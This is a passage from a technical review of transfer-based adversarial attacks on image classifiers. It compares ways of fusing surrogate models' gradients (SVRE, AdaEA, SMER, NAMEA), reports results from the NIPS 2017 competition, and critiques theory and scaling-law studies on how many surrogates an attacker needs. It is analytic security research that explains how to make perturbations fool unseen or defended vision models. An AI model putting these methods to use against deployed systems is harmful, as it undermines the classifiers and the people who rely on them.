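Dong and colleagues entered the momentum attack in a competition that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the contest had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images that resembled ImageNet photographs, then ran every defence on the results. Attacks could not query the defences and had 500 seconds for each batch of 100 images. They could change each pixel value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255, with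 the limit drawn at random for each batch. An untargeted attack earned a point each time a defence misclassified an altered image, and a targeted attack earned one each time a defence output the chosen label. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

Dong and colleagues' team won both attack tracks. In the untargeted track, it earned 78.2% of the possible points, compared with 34.6% for the one-step baseline. The team fused the logits of eight networks, four of them adversarially trained, and ran the attack for ten steps. The networks had equal weights, except for one adversarially trained Inception v3 that had a quarter of the others' weight. Despite its high overall score, the winning attack succeeded only 13.6% of the time against the defence that resisted it best, while the runner-up's success rate never fell below 34.1%.

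The win is weak evidence about fusion rules, because the runner-up, Sangxia Huang, averaged losses and scored only half a point less, 77.7%, and the two entries differed in many other ways. Huang applied small random distortions to the image before calculating each gradient and chose by trial and error which networks to attack at each step. He found little benefit in keeping ordinary networks in the later steps once the attack had fooled them, as the formulas would suggest, because with untargeted loss fusion most of the gradient would still come from those networks. The fourth-place team also added up losses, but used them to train a network that produces the perturbation in a single pass.

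The winners scored 40.2% in the targeted track and Huang 36.9%, yet the winning team reports that it saw no transfer at all in its targeted attacks. It chose to attack widely used public networks directly. For budgets below 8/255 it attacked two of them, an ordinary Inception v3 and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, and gave the second twice the weight. Its points presumably came largely from defences built on those networks, so the score is poor evidence that targeted examples transfer.

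The third-placed team in the targeted track compared loss fusion with probability fusion directly. It pointed out that $L_{prob}$ can never exceed $L_{loss}$, so lowering $L_{loss}$ also lowers an upper bound on $L_{prob}$, and that averaging losses avoids coupling all the networks inside one logarithm. In its tests of targeted attacks, loss fusion generally beat probability fusion for the same number of steps. This result agrees with the example of surrogates A and B, but Dong and colleagues found the opposite order for untargeted attacks.

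### Whether the advantage of logits has held up

Later papers often treated logit fusion as settled. *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (2020) adopted it because of Dong and colleagues' results, although those came from untargeted attacks and the new method was targeted. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) chose it for "its simplicity and effectiveness". These choices show how widely logit fusion spread, but they are not new evidence for it.

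*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) revisited the question and found the same order for untargeted attacks: logits, then probabilities, then losses. It ranked what it calls the longitude strategy, which uses the loss of one surrogate at a time, above all three. Its theoretical argument is weaker than its ranking. The paper attributes the advantage of logit fusion to a stronger gradient, but the momentum attack rescales every gradient and then keeps only signs, so overall strength has no effect and only the surrogates' relative shares matter. Its formula for the logit gradient also averages the surrogates' probabilities, whereas the exact derivative uses the softmax of their averaged logits. For surrogates A and B, this would give an error of 0.545 instead of 0.768.

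*Strength in Numbers* (2018) attacked a defending ensemble of four networks. Averaging the four losses worked slightly better than picking one network at random at each step, and much better than using only the largest loss. The attacker had full access to all four networks, so this ranking may not hold for unseen victim models.

For targeted attacks, the scale of the logits can matter a great deal. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) took four networks of different designs, held out each in turn and attacked the other three with equal weights. Attacks using ordinary cross-entropy had little success in reaching the target label on the held-out networks. Dividing the logits by five before the softmax improved the results markedly. This may help because it keeps a surrogate contributing to the gradient once it favours the target. With two classes and a margin of 10, the target's probability is 0.99995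 and the remaining error is 0.00005, so the surrogate contributes almost nothing. Dividing the logits by five reduces the margin to 2 and raises the error to 0.12. Because the method rescales every surrogate alike, the result does not show whether a network with unusually large logits dominates the fused gradient, as the formula implies it should.

Averaging the surrogates' logits gives the same result as averaging their losses when the loss is proportional to the logit. This is true of the Logit attack described by Wang and colleagues, which drops cross-entropy and instead raises the target class's logit for 300 steps. Each surrogate keeps its full weight throughout the attack, however high a probability it already assigns to the target class, and differences in logit scale between surrogates still affect the result.

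## What to do when surrogates' gradients conflict

Whichever fusion rule an attacker uses, each step follows a weighted sum of the surrogates' gradients, and that sum can be much smaller than its parts. Take an image with two pixel values and two surrogates, A and B, whose losses have the gradients

$$g_A = (3,\ 1), \qquad g_B = (-2,\ 1).$$

Surrogates' gradients conflict when they partly cancel in the average. Suppose the loss gradient over two pixels is (3, 1) for surrogate A and (−2, 1) for surrogate B. The gradients have the same sign for the second pixel but opposite signs for the first. Their average is (0.5, 1), with a length of 1.12, although the gradients themselves have lengths of 3.16 and 2.24. An untargeted attack that follows the signs of this average moves both pixels up by ε, which raises A's loss by 4ε and lowers B's by ε. Moving only the second pixel up by ε would have raised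 both losses by ε.

The average gradient can also be short when the surrogates don't conflict overall. If 30 gradients of equal length are all perpendicular, their average is only $1/\sqrt{30}$, or about 18%, as long as each one, yet a small step along it still raises every surrogate's loss. Gradients from most real surrogates are nearly perpendicular, with cosines slightly above zero. Even so, two perpendicular gradients usually have opposite signs at many individual pixels.

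In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues (not the team behind the 2016 experiment) measured the size of the averaged gradient after ten attack steps, using 1 to 30 surrogates. Under the plain momentum attack, it shrank towards zero as they added surrogates, a result they describe as complete stagnation. It did not shrink in this way under the common-weakness attack, which favours perturbations in flat regions of every surrogate's loss. They conjecture that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks point in random directions.

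Averaging gradients that point in random directions would still leave about 18% of their length, so random directions can't be the only cause if the average really reaches zero. But a small average need not stop the momentum attack, because its steps don't depend on the gradient's overall size. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the momentum attack's success rate kept rising with more surrogates, though it did worse than attacks designed to handle conflict.

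### SVRE: many small corrected steps

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, borrowed a remedy from the training of neural networks. Their attack, SVRE, replaces each step of the momentum attack with an inner loop:

1. Compute the fused gradient $g_{ens}$ of all the surrogates at the current image $x_t$, and make a working copy $\tilde{x}$ of the image.
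2. Pick one surrogate $k$ at random and compute
$$\tilde{g} = \nabla J_k(\tilde{x}) - \big(\nabla J_k(x_t) - g_{ens}\big).$$
3. Add $\tilde{g}$ to a running total and move the copy by the total's sign. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been four inner updates per surrogate.
4. Discard the copy, add the running total to the outer momentum and move $x_t$.

The bracket in step 2 is the difference between surrogate $k$'s gradient and the ensemble gradient at $x_t$. In the first inner update the copy equals $x_t$, so $\tilde{g}$ equals $g_{ens}$ whichever surrogate is picked. Later updates add to $g_{ens}$ only the change in surrogate $k$'s gradient between $x_t$ and the current copy.

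Xiong and colleagues tested SVRE on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten outer steps. They held out each of four ordinary networks in turn and used the other three to craft untargeted attacks. With momentum, plain logit averaging fooled the held-out network 84.1% of the time on average, and SVRE fooled it 93.6% of the time. Without outer momentum the gain was larger, from 62.8% to 79.0%, but SVRE still accumulated gradients in its inner loop, an advantage the baseline lacked.

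Xiong and colleagues credit the gain to lower variance among the surrogates' gradients. This is doubtful, because the correction reduces the variance that comes from picking surrogates at random, and plain averaging has no such variance since it uses all of them at every step. If the fused gradient is the average of the surrogates' loss gradients, the expected value of $\tilde{g}$ over the random picks equals the plain averaged gradient at the copy. The gain more likely comes from looking ahead, since SVRE collects gradients along a path of 12 or 16 small moves before each step, whereas plain averaging uses gradients at one point.

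### AdaEA: weights and a filter

*An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin et al., 2023) combines two kinds of surrogate. Convolutional networks, such as ResNets and Inceptions, build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Gradients differ more between the two kinds than within either.

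Their attack, AdaEA, tests each surrogate's gradient on the other surrogates before using it. It makes a trial step along surrogate $i$'s gradient and records $s_{k,i}$, the loss of surrogate $k$ on the resulting image. With $K$ surrogates, surrogate $i$ then gets the score

$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1} \sum_{k \neq i} \frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}},$$

and a softmax over the scores gives the weights. The ratio compares the loss that $i$'s gradient causes on $k$ with the loss that $k$'s own gradient causes. Chen and colleagues set β to 10, which makes the weights react strongly. Two surrogates with ratios of 0.9 and 0.7 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

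AdaEA also filters out conflict pixel by pixel. A colour pixel has three values, so each surrogate's gradient at that pixel is a three-part vector. AdaEA averages the cosines between the surrogates' vectors and leaves the pixel unchanged in that step if the average, $\bar{c}$, is −0.3 or lower. In the two-pixel example, such a filter would leave the first pixel unchanged and let the second change.

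This threshold depends on the number of surrogates in a way that the paper does not discuss. The sum of $K$ vectors of length one has the squared length $K + K(K-1)\bar{c}$, which cannot be negative, so

$$\bar{c} \ge -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

Chen and colleagues chose the threshold of −0.3 in a test with two surrogates. With four surrogates, the average can't fall below −0.33, so the filter acts only where the directions almost cancel, for instance where two surrogates pull the colour one way and two pull it the opposite way. With five or more, the average can't fall below −0.25, so the filter never acts.

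The main tests used two small convolutional networks and two small transformers as surrogates, eight other networks as victims, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 20 steps without momentum. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, AdaEA raised the average success rate from 26.6% to 45.1%. On ImageNet it raised the rate only from 46.4% to 49.4%, and nearly all of the gain was against transformers and two of the convolutional victims. In a test of AdaEA's parts, the weights alone raised the average from 27.3% to 39.8%, the filter alone raised it to 42.4%, and the two together raised it to 44.8%.

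SVRE did badly in these tests. It beat plain averaging by only 0.01 points on ImageNet and, with momentum, fell 14 points below it on CIFAR-10. But Chen and colleagues ran SVRE with four inner updates in total, which they called the default. The original setting is four per surrogate, or 16 here, so the rerun is weak evidence against SVRE.

### SMER and the non-attention attack

Other researchers have tried to use the disagreement instead of suppressing it. SMER, from *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (2024) by Tang and colleagues, perturbs the image on individual surrogates in turn. According to Wang and colleagues, it sets the surrogates' weights by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). It has nothing like SVRE's correction or AdaEA's filter.

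In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Grad-CAM, a standard visualisation method, to find a network's "attention areas", the regions of an image that matter most to its decision. Grad-CAM locates these areas from the gradients in a chosen layer. When the researchers covered ResNet-18's attention areas with noise in 1,000 photographs, the accuracy of other convolutional networks fell by up to 30%, while that of transformers fell by less than 10%. Regions that matter little to one kind of network may therefore be important to the other.

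NAMEA runs two inner loops from the same image, each with 16 updates on one randomly chosen surrogate at a time. The first loop uses the image as it is. In the second, NAMEA replaces the chosen surrogate's attention area with random noise before computing the gradient, so the gradient must come from the rest of the image. The outer step adds the final gradients of the two loops, after removing the attention area from the second. NAMEA also rescales the second loop's gradients inside the networks, which adds about 2 points. The score drops by 9.2 points without the second loop and by 7.4 without the first.

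Zou and colleagues compared the methods using Chen and colleagues' surrogates, one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Every method used momentum and randomly resized the image. The table gives average success rates against nine transformers and eight convolutional networks, and the times come from a single graphics card.

| Attack | Transformer victims | Convolutional victims | Seconds per image | Memory |
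|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 50.0% | 63.5% | 0.03 | 4.5 GB |
| AdaEA | 54.8% | 63.9% | 0.10 | 22.1 GB |
| SVRE | 55.8% | 70.4% | 0.21 | 10.2 GB |
| SMER | 72.1% | 78.5% | 0.70 | 6.1 GB |
| NAMEA | 77.5% | 83.7% | 0.91 | 6.5 GB |

### Noise or information

SVRE and AdaEA are based on the assumption that disagreement between surrogates is mostly noise. This has some support, since Wu and colleagues showed that part of a network's gradient is fine-grained noise with no effect on another network, and AdaEA's filter helped even without the new weights. But near-identical surrogates would agree almost perfectly and still give the attack little protection against overfitting.

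AdaEA's tuning tests suggest that the best way to handle conflicting gradients depends on the victim. With ResNet-18 and a small transformer as surrogates, a stricter filter, which blocks more pixels, improved success against transformers but slightly reduced it against convolutional networks. A larger β had the same effect because it shifted weight to the transformer. Some of what the attack discarded as conflict was therefore useful against one kind of victim. In the two-pixel example, the first pixel is noise if the victim resembles neither surrogate, but it is the best pixel to change if the victim resembles A.

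SMER's results also favor using surrogates one at a time, but not in every setting. In tests by Zou and colleagues, SMER beat AdaEA by 17 points on transformers and 15 on convolutional networks when both used momentum and random resizing. Without those additions, AdaEA did better on convolutional victims, 41.6% to 38.7%. Using surrogates one at a time probably works best when something else, such as momentum or random resizing, steadies the steps.

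NAMEA's second loop might help only because it supplies more varied inputs. To test this, Zou and colleagues replaced the loop's masking with random image transformations. They also gave SMER transformed copies, so that it too used two images per inner update. The version with masking still did best. This is good evidence that neglected regions contain something useful, but it doesn't show how much of NAMEA's lead over plain averaging comes from running long inner loops.

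### Success at equal cost

In the comparison by Zou and colleagues, attacks that took more computing time had higher success rates, except for the common-weakness attack. It took 0.05 seconds and reached 61.4% and 70.3% on the two kinds of victim model, higher than AdaEA on both and about the same as SVRE on convolutional models.

The methods compare similarly when we count gradients. With four surrogates, plain averaging needs four gradients per outer step. AdaEA needs 16 loss evaluations and eight gradients, four for its trial steps and, as the algorithm is written in the paper, four more for the reweighted ensemble. NAMEA needs 32 gradients, plus the work of finding the attention areas. SVRE needs 36, four at $x_t$ and two for each of its 16 inner updates. One of the two in each inner update repeats a gradient already computed at $x_t$, so an attacker who stored those four would need only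 20.

Xiong and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone explains SVRE's gain. They ran plain averaging with momentum for more steps, up to 360 gradients, the number SVRE uses in ten steps. Its success against adversarially trained victims slowly declined, and SVRE stayed well ahead. But long iterated attacks tend to overfit their surrogates, so extra steps are a poor use of the computation. Transforming the image is a better use, and their other results allow a comparison between that and SVRE. The table gives their average success rates on held-out ordinary networks and on three adversarially trained ones. All the attacks use momentum.

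| Attack | Gradients, relative to plain averaging | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1 | 84.1% | 44.0% |
| Plain averaging, resizing and smoothed gradients | 1 | 93.3% | 83.1% |
| Plain averaging, the same plus five scaled copies | 5 | 97.1% | 94.4% |
| SVRE | 9 | 93.6% | 54.2% |
| SVRE, resizing and smoothed gradients | 9 | 96.1% | 93.0% |

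With random resizing and smoothing, which require no extra gradients, plain averaging matches basic SVRE on ordinary victims and far outperforms it on adversarially trained ones. With five scaled copies, plain averaging also beats the stronger version of SVRE while using a little over half as many gradients. SVRE still improves on plain averaging when both attacks use all these transformations, reaching 98.4% and 97.4%, but it then needs 45 times the basic number of gradients. Xiong and colleagues did not test plain averaging with 45 transformed copies.

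The same pattern appears with mixed surrogates. In Zou and colleagues' tests, plain averaging with momentum and random resizing fooled convolutional victims 63.5% of the time, compared with 63.2% for NAMEA with momentum but no resizing. Against transformers, NAMEA still did better, with 58.7% to plain averaging's 50.0%.

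## Why more surrogates help, and by how much

Instead of combining a few surrogates more cleverly, an attacker can add more of them. Most of the attacks described so far used three or four. The case for using more resembles the case for polling more voters. A pollster questions a sample to learn about an electorate, and an attacker optimises an image on a sample of models to fool one outside the sample. The argument has three premises:

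1. The surrogates and the victim resemble draws from one population of models.
2. Some perturbation within the budget fools most of that population.
3. Optimising on N members of the population finds a perturbation that does nearly as well on the rest.

If all three premises hold, the image probably fools the victim, and a larger N makes this more likely. Real classifiers only partly satisfy each premise.

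### One population of models

Public classifiers are not independent draws. Most have learned from the same ImageNet photographs, and Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, point out that models trained for similar tasks tend to get the easy images right and the hard ones wrong. Dependence of this kind makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. If the losses of any two surrogates on an image have a correlation of $r$, averaging $N$ of them reduces chance variation only as much as averaging

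$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With $r = 0.1$, 64 surrogates are worth fewer than nine independent ones, and no number of surrogates is worth more than ten.

How much this hurts the attack depends on the victim. If every model, including the victim, has learned the same bias from ImageNet, exploiting that bias helps the attacker. If only the surrogates share the bias, perhaps because they are all ResNets, the perturbation can overfit to that family, and adding another ResNet will help little. A victim from a different population than the surrogates is therefore a worse problem than dependence itself, because adding surrogates from the wrong population does not correct for it.

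Yao and colleagues extend their theory to differing models by defining the population as all models with a low error rate, so that the surrogates and the victim both belong to it. This definition is broad enough to include adversarially trained networks that classify ordinary photographs well, even though tests by Dong and colleagues showed that such networks resist transferred examples much better than normally trained ones.

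### Shared features

Nothing said so far explains why a single perturbation should fool most of a population. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace it to patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some positive $\rho$. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ for each image:

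$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images but fails this test.

For example, suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values on a 0–255 scale. Each value averages 2 units above some baseline in one class and 2 units below it in the other. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 50 hides this difference in any single pixel, and a person would not see it. But the noise in the average of all 10,000 values has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so the average identifies the class almost every time. If an attacker lowers every value in an image from the first class by 8, the average moves from about 2 above the baseline to about 6 below it, and every model that relies on the average misclassifies the image.

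Training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, even one that a small perturbation can reverse. According to Ilyas and colleagues, separately trained models therefore tend to learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses one of these features works on every model that learned it.

Ilyas and colleagues' main evidence is an experiment with deliberately mislabelled images. They chose a target class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the new labels look wrong, because a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images still classified ordinary test images well. They conclude that the perturbations contained patterns that help to classify unaltered images.

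In another experiment, they built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with good accuracy and resistance to attack. When they built the set from an ordinary network's features instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. This suggests that the weakness comes partly from the data, not just from the training method.

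Several researchers have questioned the experiment with mislabelled images. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that when targets were chosen at random, faint robust cues in the perturbed images could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a version in which the target depends on the original class, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that relied on visible content in that version would learn to call dogs cats and fail on ordinary photographs, so leaked robust cues are a less likely explanation for good accuracy there.

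Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to the original test set. Wallace regards the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from errors. A network trained on another network's errors may partly be copying what that network learned, so good accuracy would be weaker evidence about the perturbations themselves. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit a classifier's peculiarities and do not reflect the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and that non-robust features need not be the only cause of adversarial examples.

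Much of this dispute matters less for transfer than it might seem, because the argument requires only some adversarial examples to use fragile patterns that models share. If both bugs and shared features exist, adding surrogates should push the perturbation towards the shared features.

How many models one perturbation can fool also depends on its size budget and on whether the attacker wants any wrong label or a specific one. In the 2016 experiment, images made on four surrogates nearly always caused the held-out network to give a wrong label, but they produced the attacker's chosen label less than half the time. With a small budget and a specific target label, even the best possible perturbation may fail to fool many models.

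### The distance to the best perturbation

Yao and colleagues study how close an attacker with $N$ surrogates can come to that best perturbation. Let $L_P(x)$ be the average loss of the whole population on image $x$, and $L_E(x)$ the average loss of the $N$ surrogates. Within the budget, $x^*$ is the image with the highest $L_P$, and $\hat{x}$ is the image with the highest $L_E$, which is what an untargeted attack looks for. The transferability error is the loss that the attacker misses:

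$$TE = L_P(x^*) - L_P(\hat{x}) .$$

The transferability error is never negative, and it is zero when $\hat{x}$ is as good as $x^*$. Zero error does not guarantee a successful attack. If $x^*$ fools only half the population, an attack with zero error may do no better.

To bound the error, add and subtract the surrogates' losses:

$$TE = \big[L_P(x^*) - L_E(x^*)\big] + \big[L_E(x^*) - L_E(\hat{x})\big] + \big[L_E(\hat{x}) - L_P(\hat{x})\big] .$$

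The middle bracket cannot be positive, since no image within the budget has a higher $L_E$ than $\hat{x}$. Each of the others is at most the largest gap between the two averages, hence

$$TE \le 2 \sup_x \big| L_P(x) - L_E(x) \big| .$$

This assumes that the attack finds the maximum on its surrogates. If conflicting gradients or a local optimum stop it earlier, the shortfall adds to the error.

For an image fixed in advance, the gap between the averages shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, like the error of a poll. But the attacker picks the image that does best on these particular surrogates, so the gap has to be small for all candidate images at once. Yao and colleagues measure this difficulty with a version of Rademacher complexity, written $\mathcal{R}_N$. It measures how well an image's losses can match random plus and minus signs assigned to the surrogates, by being high on the pluses and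 low on the minuses. If images that match well are easy to find, the attack can easily overfit its surrogates. For simple fully connected networks, $\mathcal{R}_N$ is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{N}$, and the constant grows with the networks' depth and the size of their weights.

For independent surrogates and losses between 0 and $\beta$, the final bound is

$$TE \le 4\mathcal{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{36\,\beta^2}{N} \ln\frac{4\sqrt{2}}{\delta}}$$

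with probability at least $1 - \delta$. It falls as $N$ grows, as the argument requires, but it is far too loose to predict anything for realistic numbers of surrogates. The transferability error cannot exceed $\beta$ in any case, and at 95% confidence the square root alone stays above $\beta$ until there are 171 surrogates. Choosing the theorem's free constant more favourably lowers this to 92. The largest attack in the paper used 18.

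The bound is looser when surrogates depend on one another. Suppose $k$ surrogates are independent and the other $N - k$ are exact copies of them. The bound then has an extra term under the square root, proportional to $(N-k)/N$. This term does not shrink as the attacker adds more copies, so adding surrogates lowers the bound only if they differ from those already in the ensemble.

### Vulnerability and diversity

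Yao and colleagues also split the population's average loss into two parts. Take two classes again, with true label $y$, and let $f$ be a model's output for the perturbed image. A model errs when its output has the wrong sign. If the loss is the squared error $(f - y)^2$ and $\bar{f}$ is the average output over the population, then

$$L_P = (\bar{f} - y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f) .$$

They call the squared term "vulnerability" and the variance "diversity". Increasing either one raises $L_P$, which lowers the transferability error, so they advise attackers to choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse.

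But a higher loss does not always mean that more models are wrong. The table shows four possible populations for an image whose true label is +1.

| Outputs | Vulnerability | Diversity | Average loss | Share of models in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All −0.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 100% |
| Half +0.2, half −1.2 | 2.25 | 0.49 | 2.74 | 50% |
| All +0.2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0% |
| Half +0.9, half −0.5 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 1.13 | 50% |

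In the upper two rows, the vulnerability is the same, and diversity raises the loss but halves the number of models that err. In the lower two, diversity raises both the loss and the number of errors. Spreading the outputs helps the attacker when the average model is still right and hurts the attacker when it is already wrong. Squared error does not reflect this difference because it keeps rising as an output moves further past zero, while an attack succeeds as soon as the sign changes.

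Another reason the split does not support the advice to pick diverse surrogates is that its variance is measured over the whole population on the finished image, while an attacker chooses only the surrogates. More varied surrogates may lead to a better image, but the support for that comes from the bound, which improves as dependence falls, and from experiments on choosing surrogates.

Yao and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing images) and CIFAR-10. They used 54 small networks, one for each combination of six designs (three fully connected and three convolutional), three ways of altering the training images, and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The victim was a ResNet-18 trained on the same data, and they ran the momentum attack for 20 steps.

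As the attack went on, success rates and losses rose together. Diversity was about a tenth as large as the loss, and it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Adding surrogates, up to 18 in a single attack, consistently raised the success rate. On CIFAR-10, diversity sometimes decreased as the number of surrogates grew, but it was about a hundred times smaller than vulnerability and made little difference. The experiments therefore support using more surrogates but hardly test the benefit of diversity. However, the researchers added the fully connected networks first and the convolutional ones afterwards. Since the victim was convolutional, part of the gain may come from surrogates that resembled it more closely.

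The theory's other recommendation is to use simpler surrogates when the attack overfits. In a test that limited the size of the networks' weights, average accuracy under attack was 92.1% with the tightest limit, 77.9% with a moderate one and 80.5% with the loosest. The attack was strongest with the moderate limit, and very simple networks evidently make poor surrogates. On ImageNet, the researchers fine-tuned three surrogates with a loss that also reduced their weights, and the momentum attack's success against ResNet-50 rose from 66.0% to 68.9%. This is modest support for the recommendation, because the fine-tuning may have changed more than the networks' complexity.

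### From one surrogate to 64

Liu and colleagues (2024), who had measured the shrinking of averaged gradients, ran a much larger test on ImageNet classifiers. They collected 64 public models, from AlexNet to recent vision transformers, and drew random ensembles that doubled in size from 1 model to 64. Their seven victims included Swin transformers, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt, chosen partly because their architectures differed from the surrogates'. They used 100 photographs from the 2017 competition, five target labels (cat, car, ship, deer and bird) and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack ran for 40 steps and combined the common-weakness attack with a method that computes gradients on copies of the image with altered frequencies.

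The success rate rose roughly in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the number of surrogates:

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log N + C .$$

So each doubling of the ensemble adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 32 surrogates to 64 gains about as much as going from one to two, but it takes 32 extra models instead of one. With 64 surrogates and 40 steps, the attack needs 2,560 gradients per image, not counting the altered copies.

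According to Liu and colleagues (2024), the slope $\alpha$ depends only on the victim's architecture when the target is fixed, while $C$ also varies with the target and the attack's settings. They report an overall gain of more than 30% against ordinary classifiers. With the same settings, the attack caused a Swin transformer to classify 65% of images as "car", compared with 58% for ConvNeXt and 79% for ResNeXt-50. Five of the surrogates were ResNets, which are closely related to ResNeXt, so this similarity may explain some of its higher figure.

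The logarithmic rule is only an empirical summary of these measurements. The fitted lines have mean squared errors between 0.0023 and 0.0040, so they typically miss by 5 or 6 percentage points. With 100 photographs, chance alone produces errors of about 5 points when the true rate is near 50%. The lines therefore fit about as well as one could expect, but other curves that rise quickly and then level off might fit as well. The results also varied widely for small ensembles, where much depends on which models are drawn.

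Liu and colleagues (2024) found similar lines for untargeted attacks with a budget of 2/255, but they report clear linear trends only for attacks that handle gradient conflict. A straight line against the logarithm of the number of surrogates would mean that each doubling removes the same amount of the victims' loss. That is much slower than the exponential fall they describe.

They also attacked six defended models with the same 64 surrogates. Two of the six were adversarially trained, though none of the surrogates were. The other four clean the image before classifying it, for example with JPEG compression or a denoising network. The success rate again rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of surrogates. The paper reports gains of more than 20 points against the adversarially trained models, more than 30 against DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, and more than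 70 against the high-level guided denoiser. Its introduction gives a more cautious figure of over 10% for defended models in general.

These gains bear on the premise that surrogates and victims come from one population. A victim that cleans its input may still contain an ordinary classifier, so any part of the perturbation that survives the cleaning can work as usual. The adversarially trained models differ from the surrogates more deeply, which fits their smaller gain. Liu and colleagues (2024) conclude that adding surrogates can "break" such defences, but a gain of 20 points does not show this unless the final success rate is also high. (The same study tested commercial models that accept both images and text, using a different set of surrogates.)

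### Why the line has to flatten

A success rate can't keep growing with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, because it can't exceed 100%. If an attack succeeded 60% of the time with 64 surrogates and gained 10 percentage points per doubling, the trend would reach 100% at 1,024 surrogates and give impossible values beyond that. In their untargeted tests, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a very small budget of 2/255 because larger ones quickly brought the success rate to 100%, leaving no trend to measure.

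The curve may also level off below 100%. As the number of surrogates grows, the attack approaches $x^*$, the best image for the whole population, and even that image may fail against some victims. The level depends on the budget, the target and the victim, and it cannot be determined from an experiment that stops at 64 surrogates.

The study's own theorem describes such an approach to a limit. For a targeted attack, $x^*$ is the image with the lowest average loss over the population, and $\hat{x}$ is the image with the lowest average loss over $N$ surrogates. Assume that the surrogates are independent draws from the same distribution and that $\hat{x}$ approaches $x^*$ as $N$ grows. The proof then has three steps:

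1. At $x^*$, the population's average gradient is zero, but the average gradient of $N$ random surrogates is off by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$.
2. This error moves the surrogates' best image away from $x^*$ by a distance also proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$.
3. Near its minimum, the population's loss rises with the square of the distance, so the excess loss is proportional to $1/N$.

In a one-pixel example, surrogate $k$ has the loss $(x - a_k)^2/2$, where $x$ is the pixel value and the values $a_k$ have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The best $x$ for $N$ surrogates is the average of their $a_k$. This average typically differs from the population's best value by $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, and the expected excess loss is $\sigma^2/(2N)$.

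Under this theorem, each doubling of the number of surrogates halves the remaining excess loss, so the gains shrink, whereas under the logarithmic rule they stay the same. The two can agree only over a limited range. A straight line could appear over such a range if photographs differ greatly in how many surrogates they need. Suppose some need two, others four, eight or sixteen, with equally many photographs in each group. Each doubling would then make the attack succeed on another group, until no groups remained. Nobody has tested whether this explains the line.

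Liu and colleagues (2024) warn that the theorem does not explain their measurements, and they treat it only as "a sign of convergence". All their surrogates and victims are public models pretrained on ImageNet, so the models are not independent draws from one distribution. Eight RegNets, seven VGG networks, six EfficientNets and five ResNets make up 26 of the 64 surrogates. The researchers deliberately chose victims from other families, so the victims were not random draws from the same distribution as the surrogates.

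The proof also assumes that the average gradient is zero at the best image, which the budget usually prevents. If a pixel has reached its limit of 8/255, the gradient may still push it outwards, and a small error in that gradient does not change the pixel's value. The proof therefore does not establish the $1/N$ rate for such pixels, which could converge faster. Classifiers' losses also have many local minima, so $\hat{x}$ might not approach $x^*$ at all.

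For cross-entropy loss, Liu and colleagues (2024) derive a more specific result, an excess loss of about $D/(2N)$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values and $N$ is the number of surrogates. With 150,528 values and 64 surrogates, the formula gives 1,176, while the losses in the experiment usually lie between 0 and 10. Getting a value below 10 would take more than 7,500 surrogates. The derivation equates the variation in the surrogates' gradients with the curvature of the average loss. The two are equal when labels are drawn at random from a model's own probabilities, but here the label is always the target.

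### Perturbations that resemble the target

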